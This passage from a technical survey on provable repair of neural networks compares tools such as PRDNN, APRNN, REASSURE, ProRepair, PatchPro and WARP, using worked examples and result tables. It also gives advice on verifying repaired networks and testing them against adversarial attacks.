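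Even PRoViT's test includes no foggy images of classes that were not repaired. The similar images all belong to the repaired classes, and the images used to measure drawdown are all clear. If a repair for foggy traffic lights made the network label other foggy scenes as traffic lights, neither set would show it. Testing on foggy photographs of the other classes would show whether the network has learned to recognise traffic lights in fog or merely assigns that label more often.

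## Repairing whole regions

Repairing a network on a list of images, however long, leaves almost all the inputs around them unchecked. Region repair has to find weights that make the network correct on infinitely many inputs. A computer can do this because, within any region where the network is linear, its outputs on a few inputs determine its outputs on the rest.

### Why checking corners can be enough

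Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of the polytope's corners. If the network is linear there, its output at that point is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. For example, if the "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score by 0.2 at one end of a line segment and by 0.6 at the other, it exceeds it by 0.4 at the midpoint and by at least 0.2 everywhere on the segment. Any linear requirement that holds at the corners holds throughout the polytope.

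A ReLU network is rarely linear on a whole region of interest. A repair tool can split the region into pieces on which the network is linear, change the weights until the network is linear on the whole region, or use bounds on the output instead of its exact value. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of pieces, corners or bounds involved.

### PRDNN: listing the pieces of a line or plane

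PRDNN splits the region into pieces on which the network is linear, then applies its linear program to the corners of every piece. For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur use a one-input network that outputs −px for x between 0 and 1, and qx − 1 − px for x between 1 and 2, with p = q = 1. Suppose the output must be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Before repair, it falls to −1 in this range.

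PRDNN checks the ends of both pieces: 0.5, 1 from the left, 1 from the right, and 1.5. It counts x = 1 twice because the output may jump there after the repair. Checking only 0.5 and 1.5 would not be enough, because raising q to 1.14 gives outputs of −0.5 and −0.79 there but leaves the output close to −1 just below x = 1. The check at 0.5 requires p to be between 0.8 and 1.6, and the check at 1 from the left requires it to be between 0.4 and 0.8, so p must be 0.8. The other two points then allow q to stay at 1. The repaired output goes from −0.4 down to −0.8 and back up to −0.7.

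PRDNN's activation channel keeps its original weights, so the borders between pieces don't move, and repairing the corners of the pieces is equivalent to repairing the whole region. If the linear program has no solution, no change to the chosen layer of the value channel can repair the region.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair a digit classifier on straight lines from clear digits to foggy copies. Finding the pieces of 100 such lines took one second and gave 16,024 points to check. They compared PRDNN with fine-tuning on the same number of points, sampled at random from the lines:

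| Method | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Gain on foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 min |
| PRDNN, last layer | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 2 s |

Fine-tuning with the lower learning rate did much better on foggy digits than either PRDNN repair and lost little accuracy on clear ones. PRDNN adds a proof that covers every degree of fog on the 100 lines, and it needs no learning rate. With 50 lines, fine-tuning at the higher rate stopped improving and left the network little more accurate than guessing.

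Listing the pieces takes too much computation beyond two dimensions, even on ACAS Xu networks. Property 8 covers a five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten random planes through it that contained violations. The property allows either of two pieces of advice, but a linear program can't express "or", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the original network ranked higher. The averaging argument covers a whole piece only if all its corners get the same choice. The linear program had a solution only when they repaired the last layer. Ten planes have no volume in five dimensions, so an aircraft would almost never be in a situation that the proof covers.

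### APRNN: forcing the region into one piece

APRNN requires every unit to have the same on/off state at all corners of the region, which avoids having to list the linear pieces. A first-layer unit's sum is linear in the input, so if it is positive at every corner, it is positive throughout the region. Once the first layer's states are fixed, the second layer's sums are also linear on the region, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The whole region therefore lies in one linear piece, and correct outputs at its corners prove the property.

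In the one-input example, the unit with sum qx − 1 is off at 0.5 and on at 1.5, so APRNN has to pick one state for both. If the unit must be on, changing its constant from −1 to −0.5 is enough. It then switches on at 0.5, and the output is −0.5 from there to 1.5. If the unit must be off, the smallest repair changes three values by a total of 1.13, more than twice as much. PRDNN's repair changed one weight by 0.2, because it didn't have to make the network linear on the whole interval.

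The computation needed depends on the number of corners, which can be small even for images. Tao and colleagues took five misclassified foggy pictures of the digit 8 and rotated each by seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. For each picture, the region was the set of all weighted averages of its seven rotated versions, so it had seven corners. APRNN repaired all five regions in 59 seconds without losing accuracy on clear digits. Accuracy on rotated versions of other foggy 8s that the network had misclassified before rotation rose from 37% to 98%. The proof doesn't cover rotations between the seven angles, because averaging two rotated images blends them rather than producing an image at an intermediate angle. However, when the researchers tested the original five pictures in one-degree steps, the repaired network classified 99% of these intermediate rotations correctly.

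Tao and colleagues also repaired an ACAS Xu network on the entire input space of five safety properties, including property 8. They divided the space into boxes and each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterpart of triangles. A simplex has six corners, compared with 32 for a box, which gives the repair more freedom. APRNN took 102 seconds to repair the network over 27,600 simplices, and the repaired network provably satisfies all five properties throughout that space.

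Local robustness is much harder to repair because its region is a box with one dimension for each value that can change, and each dimension doubles the number of corners. When 16 pixels of a digit could change by up to 0.1, the box had 65,536 corners and APRNN took 3.7 hours. A box that lets all 784 pixels change has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶.

### REASSURE: adding a patch to each piece

The same box has only 1,568 sides, two for each pixel, and a linear program can work from the sides instead of the corners. For example, suppose we want cx + d to be at most t for every x between 1 and 2, where c, d and t are all unknown. It is enough to find two numbers q₁ and q₂, neither of them negative, with

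q₁ − q₂ = c and 2q₁ − q₂ + d ≤ t

Since x is between 1 and 2, cx = q₁x − q₂x is at most 2q₁ − q₂. By linear programming duality, such q₁ and q₂ always exist when the requirement holds, so the substitution is exact. It adds one variable per side.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use this in REASSURE. The tool leaves the original weights alone and adds a small network whose output corrects one faulty linear piece:

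1. Find the piece that contains the faulty input. Its sides are where units switch on or off.
2. Solve a linear program for an affine function p(x) that brings the output into the allowed set throughout the piece. Keep the largest value of |p(x)| on the piece as small as possible.
3. Build a support network g(x) from ReLUs that equals 1 on the piece and falls to 0 just outside it.
4. Add the patch ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K) to the output, where K is at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input space.

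Where g = 1, the patch equals p. Where g = 0, both terms are zero and the network behaves as before. Our one-input network now outputs −1 for inputs between 1 and 2. If it must output at least −0.8 there, the patch is p = 0.2. With a support network that falls to zero over a distance of 0.1, the patch adds 0.1 at x = 0.95 and nothing below 0.9. This gradual fade keeps the output continuous, and a steeper support network narrows the strip where it happens.

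Fu and Li prove several guarantees for this construction. It is sound, meaning that a repaired network satisfies the property, and complete, meaning that the tool always finds a patch. Completeness is plausible because the network is affine on the piece, so adding an affine function can turn it into any other affine function, including a constant correct output. The repair is local in that, with a steep enough support network, outputs don't change on pieces that don't touch the repaired one. Neighbouring pieces that satisfied the property still do. The patch is minimal in that no other network that is linear on the piece and correct there has a smaller maximum change.

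The first two guarantees have exceptions. Tao and colleagues point out that two inputs in the same piece can have conflicting requirements, and REASSURE then returns an incorrect network without reporting the conflict. Two adjacent pieces with different requirements can also cause errors on their shared border. REASSURE also can't solve the previous section's example with three inputs in a row, although a repair exists, because it can't split the linear piece that contains them.

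On small networks, the patches work very well. Fu and Li tested them on a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and 125 hidden units. The network should advise "strong right" when an intruder approaches from nearby on the left, but 87 of its linear pieces in that region violated this property. REASSURE fixed all of them in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. PRDNN also fixed all of them but reduced accuracy to 85.6%. When PRDNN repaired only 10 to 50 of the pieces, it broke 4% to 8% of the correct pieces in the mirror-image situation, with the intruder on the right, while REASSURE broke none. REASSURE's patches averaged 66 new parameters each, compared with about 3,000 in the original network.

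Image networks have far more pieces, and each patch needs more parameters. Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to repair 500 pieces from the rotated-digit regions. The network grew from 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image. It did no better than before on other rotated digits.

Locality also explains why REASSURE did no better than a lookup table on foggy digits, since a patch can't help with similar images in other pieces. When Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified images from a test set of 10,000 digits, accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, about the gain expected from correcting those 100 images alone.

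Patching from a later layer reduces the size of the problem, but the locality guarantee then applies to the features entering that layer, so distant images with similar features can change too. Fu and Li patched a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, in this way. After they repaired its output on 50 photographs, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% after repair with PRDNN. PatchPro, a 2025 tool, also adds patches but builds them for whole neighbourhoods of images.

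### PREPARED and REGLO: bounds and slopes

A repair can use bounds on outputs instead of dividing the region into linear pieces and checking their corners, as long as the bounds are linear in the unknown weights. Tao and Thakur developed this idea in their 2024 tool PREPARED. Suppose a unit computes wx + b with w = 2 and b = 0, x is between 1 and 2, and the output must be at most 3. The largest output is either w + b or 2w + b, so requiring both to be at most 3 covers every x. If b stays at 0, the smallest change lowers w to 1.5.

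With 784 inputs, we can give each input a helper variable that is at least as large as its weight times either end of its range. The sum of the helper variables, plus b, is then an upper bound on the result. This takes 1,569 constraints instead of one for each of 10²³⁶ corners. Later layers need further approximations, because the exact range of a ReLU's output is not always a linear constraint on the weights. A repair may therefore exist even if this method fails to find one.

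PREPARED makes such a bound a constraint for the chosen region, so any solution comes with a proof, whereas certified training only keeps these bounds low on average. Tao and Thakur report that PREPARED corrected networks from the verification competition within 45 seconds per violated property.

REGLO, which Fu, Li and others introduced in 2024, repairs global robustness, the property that any two inputs close together in a region have similar outputs. This property applies throughout the region, not just around one image. If two inputs 0.1 apart have outputs that differ by more than 0.05, the output must change at a rate above 0.5 somewhere on the line between them. Every violation therefore involves at least one linear piece of the network with a steep slope. REGLO searches for these pieces and solves a convex optimization problem to find the smallest weight change that provably repairs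 them.

### ProRepair: splitting only where a proof fails

ProRepair combines counterexample-guided repair with the splitting that verifiers use. Ma and colleagues start with the whole region and divide it only when necessary:

1. Compute linear lower bounds on the margins across each region. If none is below zero, the region is proved.
2. In each unproved region, find the input where the sum of the negative bounds is lowest, and run the network on it. If the output is wrong, this input is a counterexample.
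3. Correct the counterexamples by retraining the early layers towards proved boxes of features, as in point repair.
4. Compute the bounds again for every region, including those proved earlier. Stop if all are proved.
5. Split each unproved region in half and return to step 2.

Step 2 can find the corner where a linear bound is lowest by setting each input separately, without checking every corner. Each input goes to the bottom of its range if the bound's slope for that input is positive and to the top if it is negative, so 784 inputs need only 784 decisions.

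Splitting tightens the bounds, but the choice of input to split matters. ProRepair scores each input by multiplying the width of its range by its total slope, which is the sum of the absolute values of its slopes in the unproved bounds. It then splits the input with the highest score. An input with a range 0.2 wide and a total slope of 3 scores 0.6, so it comes before one with a range 1 wide and a total slope of 0.1, which scores 0.1. In a test on 36 ACAS Xu networks, ProRepair repaired all of them with this rule, averaging 150 final regions and 4.4 seconds. When it always split the widest range instead, it repaired 34, averaging 358 regions and 7.5 seconds.

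ProRepair returns a network only after verifying every region, so any repair it returns is guaranteed to hold on all of them. However, it may not find a repair. Even with a positive margin, the repair loop may not terminate, because each round uses only the latest counterexamples. ProRepair exits without a repair if there are more than 10,000 regions or if it can't correct the latest counterexamples.

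### Results on ACAS Xu

Ma and colleagues used those 36 networks to compare ProRepair with APRNN on property 2, which concerns distant, slow intruders. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking between 0.9 and 21 seconds each. It occasionally called a complete verifier when its own bounds were too weak for hard cases. APRNN repaired eight, taking 20 to 26 seconds each, after the researchers had divided the input space into more than 500 parts by hand.

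This is a strong result for finding proofs, but it doesn't show how good the repaired networks are. Unlike SpecRepair's developers, Ma and colleagues don't report how much the networks' advice changed. Their version of property 2 requires "clear of conflict" to get the best score, whereas the original only forbids it from getting the worst. A network that always outputs "clear of conflict" would therefore pass their test.

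APRNN failed on network N₂,₉ in this comparison, although Tao and colleagues used it to repair the same network for five properties at once. The results may differ because they used the original properties and divided the input space much more finely. APRNN might therefore repair more networks with different settings.

### Results on images

For local robustness, Ma and colleagues took misclassified images and let only a few of their values change. Distances were 0.1 for handwritten digits and 2/255 for traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Each row gives the number of successful repairs out of 20, for one image at a time:

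| Dataset | Values that can change | APRNN | ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 15 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

On the digits with 16 free pixels, APRNN averaged more than 12,000 seconds and ProRepair less than one. Repairing several images together widened the difference. On 15 CIFAR-10 images at once, APRNN succeeded with five free values per image but never with six, while ProRepair succeeded in all 20 attempts even with ten.

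The accuracy results are less clear. Ma and colleagues found that APRNN's repairs with 16 free pixels lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by up to 20 points. Tao and colleagues had measured losses below 0.5 points with the same number of pixels, distance and network size. The two teams used different images, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the higher figure may partly reflect APRNN's settings. The difference in speed is much better supported, since both teams found that APRNN needs hours at 16 dimensions.

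ProRepair can also handle many more dimensions, up to the limits of its verifier. Ma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by swapping in different ways of computing the bounds. The table gives successes out of 50:

| Values that can change | Interval bounds | Simpler linear bounds | ProRepair's usual linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 11 | 48 | 48 |
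| 140 | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

Even the hardest of these repairs took about two seconds on average, and average accuracy afterwards hardly varied with the number of free values. Repairs failed when the tool kept splitting a region without completing a proof, so a better verifier should raise the success rate. But even 160 free values are only about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

In a final test on handwritten digits, ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 cases when all 784 pixels could change. But each pixel could change by at most 0.001, which is about a thirtieth of the 8/255 common in work on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter of one brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255. The region therefore contains infinitely many mathematical inputs, but only the original image could be stored in the same format. A proof for this region offers almost no protection against an attacker who supplies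 ordinary image files.

The verify-and-retrain loop has repaired much larger regions. SpecRepair's single-image repairs, described earlier, mostly succeeded at a distance of 0.03 with every pixel free to change, though they typically took minutes on digits and over an hour on CIFAR-10. The networks and starting images were different, so we can't compare the success rates directly. Still, these results suggest that ProRepair's advantage in the number of dimensions is only over tools based on linear programs, and that retraining with a verifier remains a serious alternative for anyone who can wait longer.

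## Direct comparisons and checks on the finished network

Most comparisons so far are between two repair tools, or between a repair tool and fine-tuning on the same fixed list. However, the PatchPro paper compares its tool with adversarial training, and the WARP paper compares its tool with the usual ways of fine-tuning a language model. Both tools did better on attacked inputs than the retrained networks, but neither study compares a guaranteed repair with adversarial training at full strength.

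### How PatchPro works

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a list of images on which an attack has succeeded. PatchPro leaves the original network alone. For each listed image, it stores the unaltered version and trains a small extra network, called a patch, for the neighbourhood of radius r around it. An indicator compares every new input with the stored images. If the input lies within r of one of them, the indicator switches on that image's patch:

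repaired scores = original scores + sum of the outputs of all active patches

PatchPro's patch for a photograph of a cat has to keep "cat" ahead of every other label throughout the photograph's neighbourhood. DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds, computes an upper limit on each other label's lead over "cat". The training loss is the sum of the positive limits. If "dog" can lead by at most 0.3, "fox" by at most 0.1, and every other limit is negative, the loss is 0.4. Gradient descent changes only the patch's weights, and a loss of zero proves the property. If the loss stays above zero, PatchPro splits the neighbourhood and repeats the training. If the loss is still above zero after a set number of rounds, PatchPro returns the network without a proof.

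Most inputs lie in no stored neighbourhood. For these, PatchPro takes the original network's label and switches on ten patches made for images with that label, choosing those whose images had the most similar scores.

On large networks, bounds computed from the pixels are too loose, so PatchPro's patches act on the features that enter the last layer. PatchPro estimates the range of these features by sampling attacked images from the neighbourhood. The samples can miss the extremes, so these repairs have no provable guarantee, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. All their CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results come from such repairs.

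### PatchPro against adversarial training

Chi and colleagues compared PatchPro with TRADES on sets of 50 to 1,000 images that PGD had successfully attacked. They ran TRADES with its default settings for 200 epochs and kept the best network. They do not state which images TRADES trained on, but it probably trained only on the attacked images, because its running time on VGG19 rose from 69 to 815 seconds as the set grew from 50 to 1,000.

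The table gives results for lists of 1,000. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack on a separate test set of 10,000 images. PatchPro did not reduce ordinary accuracy in any of these cases.

| Network | Radius | Ordinary accuracy lost, TRADES | Robust accuracy, TRADES | Robust accuracy, PatchPro | Time, TRADES | Time, PatchPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | | | | | | |
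| Small fully connected | 0.05 | 86.8 points | 9.8% | 96.6% | 103 s | 757 s |
| Large fully connected | 0.05 | 0.1 points | 66.2% | 97.2% | 108 s | 1,033 s |
| Large fully connected | 0.1 | 0.5 points | 9.2% | 97.2% | 108 s | 736 s |
| Convolutional | 0.05 | 0.0 points | 92.1% | 98.3% | 81 s | 1,002 s |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| VGG19 | 4/255 | 6.1 points | 3.4% | 93.4% | 815 s | 5,442 s |
| VGG19 | 8/255 | 8.3 points | 2.6% | 93.4% | 807 s | 5,436 s |
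| ResNet18 | 4/255 | 10.1 points | 5.2% | 88.3% | 794 s | 5,262 s |
| ResNet18 | 8/255 | 10.1 points | 5.2% | 88.3% | 791 s | 5,325 s |
| **TinyImageNet** | | | | | | |
| WideResNet101-2 | 2/255 | 43.2 points | 7.3% | 64.4% | 7,089 s | 3,261 s |
| WideResNet101-2 | 4/255 | 49.5 points | 2.1% | 64.4% | 6,976 s | 3,221 s |
| ResNet152 | 2/255 | 62.6 points | 6.1% | 68.2% | 7,504 s | 4,704 s |
| ResNet152 | 4/255 | 63.6 points | 2.0% | 68.2% | 7,500 s | 4,367 s |

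The TRADES figures are far below what adversarial training normally achieves. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and networks trained on all of them had passed 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2017. The 2.6% figure therefore mostly reflects the shortage of data. The small digit network probably ended up giving every image the same label. The comparison still shows that TRADES is a poor choice for someone whose only training data is a short list of failures.

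The CIFAR-10 tests also show that point repair does little against an attacker. APRNN corrected every listed image on both networks. PRDNN did the same for lists of up to 200 images but ran out of time or memory on longer ones. After these repairs, AutoAttack still found a new adversarial example near every listed image.

### What the indicator contributes

PatchPro's robust accuracy on VGG19 is 93.4% at both radii, whether the list has 50 images or 1,000. This equals the network's ordinary accuracy, so AutoAttack changed none of its correct predictions, a result that no adversarially trained network comes close to.

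The explanation is that, in the experiment, PatchPro chose patches based on the original network's output on the clean test image and kept the same patches for every altered copy. Suppose the original network scores a clean photograph 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and an attack reverses the two scores. If the cat patches add 5 to "cat", the attacked image scores 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so it is labeled correctly. In use, however, the system would receive only the attacked image. The original network labels that image "dog", so PatchPro would switch on the dog patches. If these add 5 to "dog", the wrong label leads by 6 instead of 1.

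A defender who had the clean image would not need patches. Returning the clean image's label for every altered copy makes robust accuracy equal to ordinary accuracy, which is what Chi and colleagues measured. They mention that a separate detector could recognise attacked images and recover their labels, but then the system is only as robust as the detector.

AutoAttack was run against the patched network with the selection of patches held fixed. In an attack on the whole system, patches would be selected again for each altered image, so the results don't measure how robust PatchPro would be in use. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that most of PatchPro's benefit comes from the selection. With a single patch for all neighbourhoods, PatchPro corrected only 8% to 18% of the listed images, and robust accuracy was below 8%.

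Inside the stored neighbourhoods, the indicator needs no clean image because it can measure the distance to the stored one. For the digit networks, a completed proof guarantees the property within these neighbourhoods. But a table that returns the stored label for any input within r of a stored image would satisfy the same property without training. The guarantee is useful only if the network is likely to receive altered copies of those exact images, not just new photographs of the same objects.

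An indicator makes more sense for ACAS Xu, because the aircraft can check in flight whether its sensor readings fall within the property's fixed input range. Chi and colleagues repaired 35 of these networks for property 2 and compared PatchPro with ART, which retrains the network itself on a verifier's bounds. Both corrected all 5,000 counterexamples held back for testing. ART changed the networks' advice on an average of 5.2% of other inputs and took 17 seconds, while PatchPro changed none and took 21 seconds. PRDNN and REASSURE changed the advice on more than 80%. PatchPro makes the network larger, since each patch is as large as the original network.

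### How WARP repairs a language classifier

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs two transformers, BERT and DistilBERT, on two binary text-classification tasks. In SST-2 the network decides whether a review is positive or negative, and in RTE it decides whether one sentence follows from another.

With two classes, the last layer has only 2 × 768 weights, which leaves little freedom to correct a long list of inputs. WARP therefore changes the layer before it, which has 768 × 768 weights. A non-linear function follows that layer, so the scores are not linear in its weights. WARP uses a linear approximation, solves for new weights, and repeats the process from those weights, whereas PRDNN and APRNN hold the on/off states of units constant.

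Each round solves a quadratic program. Let β be the list of unknown weight changes, mᵢ the current margin on sentence i, and aᵢ the rate at which that margin changes with β:

minimise (ρ/2)·‖β‖² + λ·Σ ξᵢ

subject to

- mᵢ + aᵢ·β ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0, for every listed failure
- mᵢ + aᵢ·β ≥ 0.3 for every sentence on a second list, whose labels must stay the same

The slack ξᵢ lets a round leave a failure's margin below 1, but adds a penalty to the objective. For example, if a round can raise a sentence's margin only from −0.4 to 0.8, ξᵢ is 0.2, which adds 10 to the objective when λ = 50. WARP stops when every listed failure has a margin of at least 1 on the real network, rather than on the approximation. This took four to six rounds and 9 to 77 seconds.

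The approximation can also be slightly wrong about the sentences to be preserved. On SST-2, 2 of 800 sentences ended with a margin below 0.3 for DistilBERT and 14 of 800 for BERT, though all kept their labels. The guarantee for both lists therefore comes from running the finished network on them, as it would after fine-tuning.

In some networks the layer has little influence on the scores, so the program may have no solution. WARP first fine-tunes that layer and the last layer for up to 30 steps on eight extra sentences, and keeps the version in which the layer has the most influence.

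### WARP against fine-tuning

Hsu and colleagues compared WARP with fine-tuning all layers and with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to a layer's weights. They applied LoRA to the same layer as WARP, and trained both baselines on the same failures and sentences to be preserved.

The failures came from AdvGLUE, a public collection of attacked sentences. For SST-2, there were about 105 failures, 800 sentences to preserve, and 1,207 unseen attacks. For RTE, there were about 50 failures, 200 sentences to preserve, and 222 unseen attacks. The unseen attacks were other AdvGLUE sentences made with the same six attack methods.

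| Method | Listed failures right | Ordinary accuracy | Unseen attacks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2, DistilBERT** | | | |
| No repair | 5.6% | 98.2% | 22.3% |
| LoRA | 75.9% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| WARP | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| **SST-2, BERT** | | | |
| No repair | 1.0% | 98.5% | 23.2% |
| LoRA | 91.9% | 98.0% | 60.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 93.8% | 56.7% |
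| WARP | 100% | 92.7% | 64.7% |
| **RTE, DistilBERT** | | | |
| No repair | 0.0% | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| LoRA | 62.7% | 97.0% | 32.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.8% | 36.3% |
| WARP | 100% | 83.8% | 44.1% |
| **RTE, BERT** | | | |
| No repair | 10.0% | 99.0% | 39.3% |
| LoRA | 45.5% | 99.0% | 40.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 87.4% | 40.1% |
| WARP | 100% | 86.2% | 47.9% |

WARP did best on unseen attacks in all four cases. But its ordinary accuracy was 5 to 13 points below LoRA's, and on RTE, which has only two possible answers, it got fewer than half of the unseen attacks right. Full fine-tuning also corrected every listed failure, so WARP has no advantage on those.

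Some of the gain on unseen attacks may come from reversed answers rather than robustness. When Hsu and colleagues gave WARP no sentences to preserve, DistilBERT got 79.5% of the unseen SST-2 attacks right but only 0.8% of ordinary sentences, so it had learned to reverse nearly every answer. This works on the attacks because the network originally got most of them wrong. Preserving more sentences limits the effect. With 2,400 preserved sentences instead of 800, DistilBERT reached 95.8% on ordinary sentences and 64.3% on unseen attacks, still well above LoRA's 56.7%. BERT reached 95.5% and 60.8%, which is worse than LoRA on ordinary sentences and barely better than its 60.0% on attacks. LoRA might also improve if it trained on the larger set of sentences.

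Neither baseline is adversarial training, because neither generates new attacks as the weights change. The unseen attacks are also a fixed set, so the study doesn't test what an attacker could do against the repaired network.

### What WARP's certificate covers

WARP also gives each repaired sentence a certified radius, and no change smaller than this radius can alter the sentence's label. The radius is the sentence's margin divided by twice an upper bound on how much the repaired layer and the last layer can magnify a change.

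The certificate covers changes to the vector of 768 numbers that enters the repaired layer. An attacker changes words, and the certificate includes no limit on how far a new word can move that vector through the earlier layers. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the median radius was 0.21. Of the 1,207 unseen attacks, only five produced a vector within 20 radii of a repaired sentence, and the median distance was 37 radii. The certificate therefore provides almost no information about real attacks on the text.

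The certified radius is also very conservative. When Hsu and colleagues added random changes to the vectors, labels typically began to flip at 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. Random changes usually do less harm than deliberately chosen ones, so the true safe distance could be much smaller than these distances.

### Comparisons of repairs without a guarantee

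Papers on two recent tools without guarantees also report better results than adversarial training. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) compares the values inside a network on ordinary and attacked inputs, then shifts or switches off the units that behave most differently, without changing any weights. The baseline is Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarial training method. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, accuracy under PGD was 63.3% with DeepProv and 35.2% with adversarial training. On handwritten digits, the two were about equal under PGD, but adversarial training led by 79.2% to 62.8% under one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. Adversarial training also led by about two points on two malware detectors.

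The ResNet18 result warrants caution for two reasons. On that network, DeepProv applies its changes only to inputs that a separate detector flags as attacked, so an attacker could try to evade the detector. The stated perturbation limit is also 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, and few defences for colour images aim to withstand perturbations that large.

In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) insert a few lines of arithmetic between a network's features and its final layers. One line might replace feature 3 with feature 100 plus 3.267. Their tool, DefEnSyn, searches for several such programs and picks one at random for each input. On ImageNet classifiers, it raised accuracy by 71 points under attacks that limit the change to each input value, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point. It improved accuracy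 under attack more than the adversarial training methods they tested, and the search took hours instead of days.

All of these attacks were limited to querying the network for its scores. The repair programs consist of simple operations such as addition and taking a maximum, so an attacker with the weights could also compute gradients through them and average those gradients over the random choices. Until somebody runs that attack, the results support DefEnSyn only for systems whose weights stay secret.

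A fairer comparison would run every method on the same networks and data. *AIREPAIR* (2022) describes a platform for this and reports tests of five repair techniques on 11 types of network.

### Verifying again with a second tool

Anyone deploying a repaired network should first run checks that the repair tool did not perform. These checks should cover the complete system as it will run, including any indicator, detector or random choice, with the weights already rounded to their final format.

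When a repair targets a finite list of inputs, running the finished network on every one is enough to check whether they are fixed. This check matters most after retraining, because *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that retraining does not always correct the intended defects. If a listed input still fails, either the repair is incomplete or someone exported the wrong weights.

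A guarantee over a region can be checked with a second verifier, preferably one that shares no code with the first, since verifiers have bugs. The property should be stated in terms of the actual inputs. If the second verifier finds a counterexample and the deployed system also fails on it, the guarantee does not hold for that system. Either the first verifier has a bug or its proof covered something else, such as unrounded weights or a range of features estimated from samples. If the second verifier times out, the first proof is neither refuted nor confirmed.

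### Attacking the repair itself

The next step is to attack the system with full knowledge of how the repair works. The right attack depends on the repair:

- If an indicator chooses patches, choose them again for every altered image, and search just outside the stored neighbourhoods.
- If a detector decides when to apply the repair, look for inputs that both evade the detector and get the wrong label.
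- If the system picks among several repairs at random, average the gradients over many picks.
- If the repair used a fixed list of attacked sentences, generate new word changes against the repaired network.

Choosing patches or flagging inputs involves abrupt switches, which provide no useful gradient for gradient attacks. Tests should therefore also include an attack that needs only the network's output scores, such as Square Attack.

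An attack that succeeds inside a proved region means the same as a counterexample from the second verifier. An attack that succeeds just outside it means the region was too small for this attacker. If the attack works only when it can influence the indicator or the detector, the robustness came from that component and the network itself is still vulnerable. If an attack that uses only scores does better than one that uses gradients, the likely cause is gradient masking.

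### Measuring drawdown

A single accuracy figure can hide new errors, because corrected inputs offset them. If a repair corrects the classification of 100 images but causes 75 others to be misclassified, accuracy still rises. It is better to count the two groups separately for each class.

*Arachne* (2019) presents a tool that tries to correct one frequent type of error by changing a few weights. Retraining corrected more images than this tool, and in one case it raised accuracy on the training data from 85.3% to 85.5%. But retraining also caused more new errors, including many in classes unrelated to the original error. *NeuRecover* (2022), which uses a network's training history to choose which weights to change, found the same pattern when correcting cats that a CIFAR-10 network had labelled as dogs. Its repairs often caused about a tenth as many new errors as retraining, and never more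 than a quarter as many.

If the new errors are mostly in the class that the repair moved inputs away from, the repair has probably shifted a whole border, as in the worked example with classes A and B. Adding examples from that class to the inputs to be preserved may help. If the errors are spread across many classes, the change to the weights was probably too large, and a different layer or a lower learning rate is worth trying. With only two classes, a large gain in accuracy on attacked inputs and a large loss on ordinary ones suggest that the network is reversing its answers.

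### Testing unseen failures and other perturbations

The simplest reason for a repaired network to fail on unseen inputs is that it has memorised the examples on the repair list. If a repair corrects most of the list but not a part that was held back, it has memorised its examples. Sotoudeh and Thakur held back a quarter of the list in one of their fine-tuning baselines and stopped training when accuracy on that part began to fall. The obvious remedy is a longer list. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments with DistilBERT on SST-2, accuracy on unseen attacks was 33.2% after a repair with 10 sentences and 69.0% after one with 108, though ordinary accuracy fell from 97.9% to 91.4%.

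A repair can generalise to new images and still fail against other attacks. Ben Hmida and colleagues repaired a digit classifier using examples from Square Attack, which raised accuracy under that attack from 38.4% to 58.3%, but under PGD only from 3.5% to 5.9%. A repair based on the one-step gradient attack raised accuracy under PGD to 73.8% but hardly helped against Square Attack. The tests should therefore include attacks that the repair did not use, larger perturbations, other ways of limiting perturbation size, and ordinary changes such as fog and rotation. If the network fails one of these tests, the repair has blocked only some of the ways to cause the error, and the next repair needs examples of the new kind of failure.

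Any further repair changes the system, so the evaluator has to rerun every check, including the proofs of properties that held before. Inputs that guided the new repair no longer count as unseen, so the evaluator also needs new ones.

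## Systems too large to verify

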